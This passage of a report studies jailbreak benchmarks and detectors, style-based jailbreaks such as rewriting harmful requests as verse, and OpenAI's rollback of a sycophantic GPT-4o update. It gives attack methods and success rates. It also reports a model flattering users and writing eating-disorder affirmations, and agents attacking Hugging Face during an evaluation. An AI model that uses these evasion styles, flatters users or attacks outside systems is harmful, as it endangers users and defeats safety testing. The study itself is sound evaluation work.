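| Algorithm | Effectiveness | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankBySuccess | 75% | 58% | 67% |
| CombinedSelection | 70% | 67% | 100% |
| BestPerGoal | 60% | 75% | 100% |

The library's choice depends on what it wants to know. RankBySuccess gives the most alarming result, while BestPerGoal best shows which endings each chatbot will give away.

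### What the selected prompts achieved

The real experiment shows the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tested single-message benchmarks on ten models they hadn't used to build the benchmarks. WildJailbreaks, in the second row, is an older public set of jailbreak prompts.

| Test set | Effectiveness | Versatility | Coverage | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 18.4% | 100% | 75.6% |
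| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 63.2% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Most effective single attack program | 69.9% | 76.2% | 98.5% | 77.8% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% | 86.7% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 81.0% | 100% | 75.6% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% | 84.4% |

RankBySuccess raised effectiveness by almost 29 points over a random choice from the same pool, but it made the benchmark worse at comparing systems. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the random choice separated 39 and RankBySuccess only 32. When most prompts succeed against most models, the scores cluster at the unsafe end, much as they cluster at the safe end of a saturated benchmark. BestPerGoal separated 38 pairs and is probably the better choice for an agency comparing products.

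RankBySuccess also dropped 45 of the 200 seeds. The development models resisted these requests best, so another system's failure on them might be especially informative. The 500 prompts in RankBySuccess include 140 on misinformation and only 27 on harassment, but nobody chose these proportions to reflect how much each topic matters to users.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the RankBySuccess benchmark on 13 held-out models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Its prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time on every model, and on ten of them the success rate was higher than the average for the development models. This is good evidence that prompts that jailbreak several small models often work on larger ones too.

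The 13 models don't include the hardest one from the first experiment, a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, which interrupt harmful output inside the model. The benchmark succeeded on that model only 7.0% of the time. The other nine models in that experiment must therefore have averaged about 90%, which makes them hard to tell apart. Seven of the 13 also belong to, or derive from, the Llama and Gemma families, so they aren't a fully independent test of prompts developed on those families.

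Zhang and colleagues checked for bias towards particular model families by rebuilding the benchmark without any Llama models in development, then doing the same with Gemma. Success rates on related models changed by at most 1.6 points, and no model they reported moved more than one place in the ranking. This makes such bias unlikely, but it doesn't show that the prompts would work on the best-defended products of 2026. In the JailBound experiments, prompts adapted to one open-weight model succeeded far less often on Claude Opus 4.5 than on weaker systems.

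### Adding a model or an attack

To add an attack, testers run it on every seed with every development model, add the new prompts to the pool and select prompts from the pool again. To add a development model, they run all the existing attacks on it. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark with one to four models and one to four attack programs. Its effectiveness on the held-out models rose as they added more, and ended well above the average for a single model or a single program.

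Part of the gain from new attacks comes from the selection rule. If the benchmark stays at 500 prompts and the development models stay the same, a bigger pool can raise but not lower the success rate of the top 500 on those models. With one development model, each prompt either works or doesn't, so RankBySuccess has to choose at random among those that work. Adding models allows a finer ranking. With four, for example, it can rank a prompt that defeats all of them above one that defeats two.

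Zhang and colleagues say that an update needs minimal human effort, which seems plausible when the attack's code is public. If it isn't, a person or an AI agent has to write the code, as Jailbreak Foundry's agents do. An update can also take considerable computing time. One of the attack programs would have run for more than a week on a high-end graphics processor even at half its original search length, so the researchers shortened the search further.

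### Do two editions measure the same thing?

A renewed benchmark is most useful if its scores mean the same thing from one edition to the next. Zhang and colleagues built a second edition that shared no prompts with the first and compared how the two ranked ten models. The rank correlation was 0.822, which means 41 of the 45 pairs of models stayed in the same order. The first edition couldn't reliably separate 13 of the 45 pairs, so the four reversals could easily be chance.

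The result is encouraging for buyers who only want to know which system is safer. But the model with circuit breakers is so far ahead of the others that it makes agreement easier. It probably came first in both editions, which would account for nine of the 41 agreements.

Rankings also can't show whether the second edition was as hard as the first. Zhang and colleagues don't report its success rates, and there is reason to expect lower ones if both editions came from the same pool. Suppose 700 prompts in the pool defeat all four development models. If the first edition uses 500 of them, the second can use the other 200 but must add 300 that defeat only three models, so the success rate on the development models falls from 100% to 85%. Every system would look safer in the second edition without having changed. New attacks could refill the pool, but they might also make the new edition harder.

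Testers can measure the difference by running both editions on the same unchanged systems with the same judge. MLCommons would also need this check between its versions. Open-weight models suit it well because testers can store an exact copy. The comparison should cover each hazard separately, since an edition could become easier on privacy and harder on violent crime while the average stayed the same.

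The same comparison can reveal contamination. Suppose stored models that predate the first edition's publication fail on 60% of its prompts and 50% of the second edition's, so the second edition is about 10 points easier. A newer system that fails on 20% of the first edition should then fail on roughly 10% of the second. If it fails on 40% of the second instead, that would suggest its developer had trained it on the published prompts. Zhang and colleagues present renewal as an answer to contamination, but they don't report training a model on one edition and testing it on the next, which would show how much protection a new edition gives.

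### What new prompts can't supply

A new edition may offer only modest protection if it uses the same seeds and attack programs. A developer could run those programs itself and train on thousands of similar prompts, which would probably improve its score on every later edition built the same way. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts resist saturation better, although differences in the benchmarks' ages complicate that comparison. JBDistill instead uses machine-written prompts, on the assumption that they can be replaced faster than they stop being useful as tests.

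Maple and colleagues also criticise JBDistill for not weighing the risk of misuse and gaming against the benefits of publishing its judge and test set. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ethical risk is small because the attacks' code was already public. This argument applies better to the attack programs than to the selected prompts, because a short list of prompts that work on most models saves an attacker from having to run the programs and sort the results.

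Selection also favours prompts that work on small models. If a jailbreak requires the model to follow a long chain of instructions, a small model may misinterpret the request and give a harmless answer. JBDistill would discard that prompt even if it worked on a much more capable system. Adding a stronger development model would help, but it would cost more to run. If the judge wrongly flags harmless answers of a certain style, the prompts that produce them will also seem unusually successful and are more likely to be selected.

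The conversation benchmarks are also limited because they use fixed scripts. Each script includes replies written by a development model, and the system under test supplies only the last answer. CombinedSelection reached 78.1% effectiveness in this format. The judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 98 of 100 sample conversations, but it ignores harmful material spread over earlier replies.

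Adding a hazard is easier in JBDistill than in JailBound because JBDistill's judge receives the seed along with the answer. Testers can write seeds for a new hazard without necessarily retraining the judge. However, the judge checks whether the answer faithfully fulfils the request in the seed, so it can detect a harm only when someone has written a request for it. It therefore misses harms that arise without a harmful request, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

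## How safety tests fare when a new prompt style appears

JBDistill can renew its prompts with little effort, but it writes them using existing attacks. Anyone who relies on a chatbot also needs to know how it will handle attacks that don't exist yet. Researchers can't run those, but they can test systems on a familiar form of request, then on an unfamiliar one, and check how well the first results predicted the second.

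### Plain requests and known jailbreaks

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), an early comparison of this kind, tested 13 models with 1,442 harmful requests, each sent plainly and then inside six known jailbreaks. It also tested whether the models could recognise harm, by asking them to choose between a harmful and a harmless answer and to judge whether a given answer was safe. The table shows how often five of the models failed, with the average for all 13.

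| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Choosing an answer | Judging an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00% | 0.02% | 4.30% | 7.66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00% | 13.56% | 6.45% | 15.11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00% | 23.58% | 20.53% | 10.64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.08% | 7.37% | 66.08% | 42.96% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.07% | 39.55% | 8.18% | 31.66% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.80% | 23.47% | 26.52% | 28.56% |

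A model's results on plain requests did not reliably predict how it handled jailbreaks. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had perfect scores on plain requests, but jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude 3 Haiku and worked nearly a quarter of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3 8B failed on 30 plain requests but resisted jailbreaks far better than Qwen1.5-14B, which failed on only one. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two failure rates is only about 0.30, which could easily be chance with so few models.

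Models that were good at refusing harmful requests weren't always good at recognising harm. Llama 3 8B failed two-thirds of the time when choosing between answers. Some failures on this task were refusals to do it, which account for 13.87 percentage points of Llama 2 13B's 31.62% failure rate. The failure rates therefore overstate how often models preferred a harmful answer.

Mou and colleagues also tested several of the prompt types that SAIF adds in its last stage, with mixed effects. Giving the model the role of an AI assistant made jailbreaks less successful on all 13 models. Adding three harmless worked examples to that role made jailbreaks more successful on all ten open-source models but not on the three commercial ones. Step-by-step reasoning made 11 of the 13 models worse at choosing the harmless answer. A tester couldn't have predicted all of these results, which is a good reason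 to test prompt types separately.

Measured failure rates also depend on the judge. Mou and colleagues had four judges assess six of the models. All four ranked the models in the same order, but the failure rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 14.86% to 38.74% across judges.

The models are now old, and the six jailbreaks were already known when Mou and colleagues chose them. One of the six was called "Poems", but the main results combine all six into one rate, so they don't show whether "Poems" worked unusually well.

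### Old hazards in verse

A year later, many newer models turned out to be seriously vulnerable to prompts written in verse. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,200 prompts on twelve hazards from MLCommons' general safety benchmark as poems. The requests stayed the same, so comparing the poems with the original prompts comes close to isolating the effect of style.

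Researchers sent prose and verse versions of the same prompts to 25 models from nine companies, which produced about 60,000 answers. Three open-weight models judged each answer by majority vote, and people reviewed uncertain cases. The attack success rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse.

The increase varied greatly between companies. It was about 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 7 for OpenAI's, but 57 for Google's and 62 for DeepSeek's. It varied less between hazards and was at least 24 points for each of the twelve.

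A small test could have found the problem if testers had thought to include verse. If a model fails on 43% of verse prompts, ten of them chosen at random have a 99.6% chance of exposing at least one failure.

Across the 25 models, the rank correlation between failure rates in prose and verse is about 0.77, so models that did well in prose usually did comparatively well in verse. But a model's prose rate was a poor guide to how often it would fail in verse. Five models had prose rates between 2% and 3%, and their verse rates were 0.60% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.73% for GPT-5 Mini, 5.45% for Claude Opus 4.1, 9.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55.44% for Qwen3 Max.

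One likely explanation is that models learn to understand many more styles than their safety training covers, so they can follow requests written as poems without having learned to refuse them. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that some smaller models may do better because they don't understand the poem. This fits the GPT-5 family, where the smallest model was the safest, but not OpenAI's two open-weight models, where the smaller one failed more than twice as often as the larger one when prompts were in verse.

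### How far to trust the poetry figures

The study's best-known figure is a 62% success rate for 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand. This is weaker evidence about verse than the 43% figure, because they report no results for the same 20 requests in prose, and the requests might have succeeded often in any form. Some of the text also disagrees with the tables. For example, the text gives a range of 45% to 55% for Anthropic's models on these poems, while the table gives 10% to 45%.

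The three judges were also among the 25 systems under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the verse. MLCommons forbids systems under test from helping to write its attacks. The overlap might affect comparisons between models, though it can't easily explain a large increase across so many of them.

Bisconti and colleagues call their success rates a likely lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they acknowledge that language-model judges tend to flag too many answers as unsafe, which would raise the rates. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge can change conclusions about whether jailbreaks work, and that judges asked for a single verdict tended to agree less with people. In Bisconti and colleagues' poetry study, people labelled 600 of the answers and agreed strongly with the judges, so judge error probably doesn't account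 for most of the 35-point increase.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, a follow-up from December 2025, applied the idea to Portuguese and noted that the original study had not yet been peer reviewed. The same laboratory then tested whether the weakness extended beyond poetry.

### From verse to five other styles

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (April 2026) rewrote MLCommons prompts in five more styles, including bureaucratic language and theological debate. They tested 31 models, many of them newer than those in the poetry study. The attack success rate was 3.84% for the original prompts and 55.14% for the rewritten ones, ranging from 36.83% to 64.68% depending on the style.

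Five models clearly appear in both studies, which makes it possible to check whether resistance to verse carried over to the new styles.

| Model | Prose, 2025 | Verse, 2025 | Five other styles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82% | 8.94% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.88% | 23.26% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.14% | 43.44% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.52% | 49.61% | 61.5% |

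The models rank in almost the same order in the last two columns, but the rates are very different. In late 2025, a tester could reasonably have concluded from the verse results that a change of style barely affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Five months later, other styles worked on it about a quarter of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's failure rate rose from under 10% to over 50%.

Part of this difference may come from changes to the tests other than prompt style. The new prompts also give the model an analytical task, such as interpreting the text, and two of the three judges are different.

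The instructions to the judges are a bigger concern. They require judges to mark uncertain cases as unsafe, and they list refusing the request among the conditions for a safe answer. Read strictly, they would fail a harmless literary analysis because it doesn't refuse anything. Plain requests rarely lead to such answers, so this rule could inflate the gap between plain and rewritten prompts. The 55% is therefore less certain than the study's size suggests.

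### Why a random split flatters a detector

Many companies protect a model with a detector, a separate program that reads each prompt and tries to block attacks. Developers train the detector on one part of a collection of prompts and test it on the rest. How they divide the collection can greatly change the detector's score.

The library could build a detector for messages that try to extract an ending. Readers share tricks that work, so each trick appears many times in the library's records, applied to different novels. The table uses assumed detection rates of 99% for attempts that use a trick from the detector's training data and 40% for attempts that use a new one.

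| How the library divides its records | What the test contains | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Almost entirely tricks from the training data | 99% |
| By date | Later messages, 30% of which use new tricks | 81% |
| By family of tricks | Only tricks from a family left out of training | 40% |

The detector's ability is the same in every row. A random split gives a high score because it puts copies of the same trick in both the training data and the test data. The library would get that score in practice only if readers tried no new tricks.

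Real detectors show a similar drop. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts, and measured the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

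A detector that used Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the data was split at random. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested the detector on it. Given one malicious and one harmless prompt, the detector rated the harmless one as more likely to be malicious 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

The detectors seem to have partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a detector can do well by recognising, say, the format of an office email. Another classifier, using the same internal activity, identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time. But the scores also fell on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, so this can't be the whole explanation. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed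 the gap.

Splitting data by date tests a detector on new kinds of attack only if some first appear after that date. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, compares all three ways of dividing the data. One of its detectors caught 99.9% of known attacks with a random split and 96.2% with a split by date. But the date split put earlier traffic from every attack family in the training data and later traffic from the same families in the test. When the researchers left a whole family out of training, the detector caught an average of only 25.8% of that family's attacks. These rates may not apply to prompts, because network traffic isn't language, but splitting prompts by date has the same problem.

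Testers also have to set the detector's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, without looking at the test data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that adjusting a threshold on the final test gives a detector information it wouldn't have in use. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) avoids this by using only known sources to set the threshold.

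### A jailbreak detector followed for ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at the start of testing to 5.5% by the end.

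They then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far. In one version, it learned from the correct labels, which in practice would mean paying people to label every prompt. In the other, it used its own predictions from the week before as labels. The table shows the results over the nine months, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
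| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.7% |

A detector can keep up with general-purpose jailbreaks by learning from its own classifications. Piet and colleagues explain that these jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector still recognised most new versions and could learn from them before they changed further.

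Retraining a detector on its own verdicts requires a detector that is accurate to begin with, because one that starts with too many mistakes can relearn them every week. With only one week of human labels and a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector retrained this way caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, while the one that was never retrained caught 98.0%.

The data may also make the task look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues describe the dataset as real user interactions, but about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are simulated. They took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users voted on them, and used the votes to estimate how often people would have used each one. They added a different harmful request to each prompt. Each jailbreak therefore appears about 39 times on average, which gave the detector many chances to learn its wording. Real users might alter the wording more.

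### Attacks the detector had never seen

The same researchers tested the retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. They compared it with a method they call active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads.

Active monitoring starts when a moderation tool flags a model's answer as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and the system tries the same jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the prompt counts as a general-purpose jailbreak. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each method caught.

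| Attack | Retrained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

A detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in a test split by date missed at least 86% of the successful attacks from two new families. The first result is useful for estimating how well the detector keeps up with gradual change, and the second for showing what can happen when someone introduces a different kind of attack.

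Active monitoring did much better than the detector on the new attacks but worse on the ordinary ones. On those, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It also acts only after the model has produced an answer. Piet and colleagues suggest using it alongside the detector, so that people can study what it finds and add new examples to the training data.

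Verse would probably be difficult for active monitoring, because the system may not be able to separate the request from the rest of the poem. The method also relies on a moderation tool to notice the original harm, so it can find an unfamiliar attack only when the attack leads to a kind of harm that the tool already recognises.

Piet and colleagues limited the study to single messages and assumed that attackers wouldn't change their prompts to avoid the detector. Tests with fixed sets of attacks underestimate how well attackers do when they adapt to a defence. Fomin cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

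### Updating the test and updating the defence

When a new prompt style appears, testers can add it to a benchmark, and developers can train a model or detector to resist it. If the library discovers that readers can get the chatbot to reveal endings by asking in verse, it can add ten poems to its test. The next test will then show the weakness, but adding the poems won't stop the chatbot from giving away endings.

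To fix this, the supplier can train the chatbot on some poems while the library keeps others for the test. That would show whether the chatbot can handle verse, but not whether it can handle the next style. To estimate that, the supplier could take six styles, verse and the five from Galisai and colleagues, then train on five and test on the sixth. Repeating this for each style would take six rounds of training and give a range of results, which is useful because some styles may be much harder to resist than others.

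Safety filters can be less accurate on new prompts even when the prompt style isn't new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the accuracy of several filters on 1,300 public benchmark prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Even the smallest drop in accuracy on the new prompts was 6.3 percentage points. Some filters' training data may have included the public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder.

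Developers also need to rerun the old tests after they update a defence. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors and twelve attack families, found that improving detection of one family can make a detector worse at catching others. An average score across all the families could hide that decline.

Defences can also change faster than the tests for them. A company can retrain a detector every week, though retraining the model behind it can take months. MLCommons published its last two jailbreak benchmarks eight months apart, and in that time a detector retrained weekly would change about 35 times. A published score would then apply to a detector the company no longer uses, so testers should report the date and version of the defence as well as the version of the benchmark.

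## How OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy in GPT-4o

A chatbot can give harmful answers even when users don't disguise their requests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's two published accounts of the failure describe what its release tests covered and why it released the update despite some testers' doubts.

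### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

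Users had complained almost immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

At the end of April, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. On 2 May it published a more detailed account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.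 Willison (2025), who had criticised the first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### Harm from an ordinary conversation

Flattery from a chatbot can do harm because people ask chatbots whether to stop a treatment, confront a relative or trust a suspicion. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. The user didn't need a jailbreak, and someone who really had the disorder could have made the same request without trying to trick the model.

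The best evidence of harm comes from experiments published six months later. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The conflicts were fairly minor, and people stated their intentions just after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show what they went on to do.

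Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't be used to measure the harm done by the April update, which was available for only a few days. Some of the conversations began before the update or continued long after it, and a list of cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

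### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI ran several kinds of tests before the release, and most of the results were good. The table combines OpenAI's second account with reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Test | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness on stored prompts | Generally good |
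| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users preferred it and returned more often |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
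| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

An A/B test gives the new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one. OpenAI trusted its A/B test results over the doubts of its expert testers, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test had a worse problem than a lack of information about sycophancy, because a test that rewards approval and return visits can favour the more harmful of two models. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

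Averages also hide harm to small groups. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 participants would include about seven such users. Even if the new model seriously harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly change.

### A known harm with no release test

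Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years by then. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user challenged a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for use in training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This was a warning about user feedback 18 months before OpenAI added its thumbs-up signal. The researchers had also published their test questions and code.

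OpenAI knew about the problem too. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It also had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of this work had become a release test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

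In the matrix of awareness and understanding, sycophancy was therefore an unknown known for the release tests, because researchers understood it but the tests did not cover it. The label fits OpenAI less well, since some of its employees were aware of the risk. Better forecasting would have helped little. OpenAI needed someone responsible for turning a known concern into a test, with the authority to stop a release if the model failed.

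### Which tests would have caught it

More jailbreak tests wouldn't have caught the sycophancy, because it appeared in replies to questions the model was right to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that sycophancy can change when jailbreak results barely do. GPT-4o and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored within 0.7 percentage points of each other on each of the four groups of jailbreak prompts. But on a new sycophancy evaluation, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052.

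A new hazard with its own judge would have had a much better chance of catching the sycophancy, depending on how it was measured. Suppose the library's chatbot starts commenting on detective stories that readers have written, and praises nine out of ten weak ones. The testers could adapt a method from Sharma and colleagues, which compares the feedback on a text when the user claims to like it and when the user claims to dislike it. But if the chatbot praises weak stories whatever the user claims, the difference is zero and the chatbot passes again. To catch this, the testers would need an outside standard, such as editors' opinions of the same stories.

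Comparing each version only with the previous one has a similar weakness. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A test for sudden changes might have caught the April update but missed any sycophancy already present in the March version.

OpenAI's accounts don't include a sycophancy score for the withdrawn model, so nobody outside the company can check which of these tests it would have failed. A sycophancy test would also have prevented the release only if a poor score could block it. OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop launches. It might have given the A/B test results more weight than a poor sycophancy score, as it did with the testers' doubts.

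Only the testers who raised those doubts noticed anything wrong. They weren't working from a list of hazards, so they could react to behaviour that nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI could have followed up on their impressions with a specific check, such as giving the old and new versions a hundred bad plans and asking people which version was more honest about them. That would probably have taken a few days.

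### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, consider an opt-in trial phase for some updates and explain the known limitations of new versions.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first major test of these changes. Besides the lower score on stored conversations, OpenAI reported that sycophancy in early real-world use was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce the behaviour, but the model may learn forms of sycophancy that the grader misses. The real-world figures are more convincing than the score on stored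 conversations because OpenAI didn't choose the questions, but if the same grader scored the answers, its errors could affect both results.

OpenAI then added tests for related harms. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts, and the company created separate evaluation prompts for emotional reliance. By September 2026, the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included long conversations with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, and a judge checks every reply instead of only the last. These tests combine a new hazard with a new interface, and they can catch a model that gives in gradually.

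### Newer models and new ways of asking

The form of the request also matters when testing for sycophancy. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and varied how the user sought agreement. The table shows how much adding "right?" to a claim changed how often two OpenAI models agreed, compared with asking a neutral question.

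| Model | Change in agreement with "right?" |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −28 points |

A tester who used only this phrase would think the newer model was no longer sycophantic. But when the user said they had already chosen and then asked if their choice was the better one, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 48 points more often than with the neutral question. In 103 of the 106 models, a hesitant "maybe?" also drew more agreement than a confident "right?" Parikh suggests changing the phrasing for each release, since developers may train models against familiar wording. The models could answer only yes or no, so the results are weak evidence of how they would handle a long conversation.

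Sycophancy may also be more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even models with only basic training deferred to a false claim in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer after the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version with further training. A release test that covers only one of these behaviours could easily miss a change in the other.

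User feedback may not be the main source of the problem either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models before and after preference training, the stage that teaches a model which answers people like. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage, in which the models learned from example answers. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, which concerns a sudden increase in one much larger model with a different reward signal. But it means that developers should test for sycophancy after every update, including those that don't use new feedback data.

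### Was the failure obvious beforehand?

The correct warning is easy to pick out once everyone knows what went wrong. Experienced testers probably also feel uneasy about many versions that turn out to be fine, but nobody writes postmortems about those. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers express doubts about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. About 77% of their warnings would then be false alarms. A company that cancelled every update its testers doubted would lose a lot of useful work.

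However, delaying an update for more tests is much less disruptive than cancelling it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. At the rates assumed here, false alarms would have delayed one or two of them, perhaps by a week each. Those delays seem reasonable for a product that 500 million people used every week.

It is harder to establish how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that three employees described a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both accounts have weaknesses, because OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, and the employees spoke months later, when they knew which concern had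 proved right.

Even the vaguer version justified more testing. The doubts were about the model's manner, which the A/B test couldn't assess reliably because people often like flattery, and OpenAI's own rules already discouraged sycophancy. Releasing the model without a specific check for sycophancy was therefore a mistake on the evidence available at the time. It would be much less fair to blame testers for missing a harm that hadn't been researched and had raised no doubts.

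Testers also have to consider the harm an evaluation itself can cause. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation that July had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

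## How risk assessment and open-ended auditing look for unlisted risks

Most safety benchmarks look only for failures that their designers have already described. Yu and colleagues showed how common this is in a January 2026 review of 210 benchmarks. They searched preprints and major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness" or "adversarial". They read the results in batches until new ones stopped revealing new methods or topics, which happened after about 160 benchmarks, and then coded 50 more to check.

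To keep the coding consistent, two of the five researchers first coded ten items separately and discussed every difference. The team then tightened its rules and divided the benchmarks among its members, and a second person checked each share.

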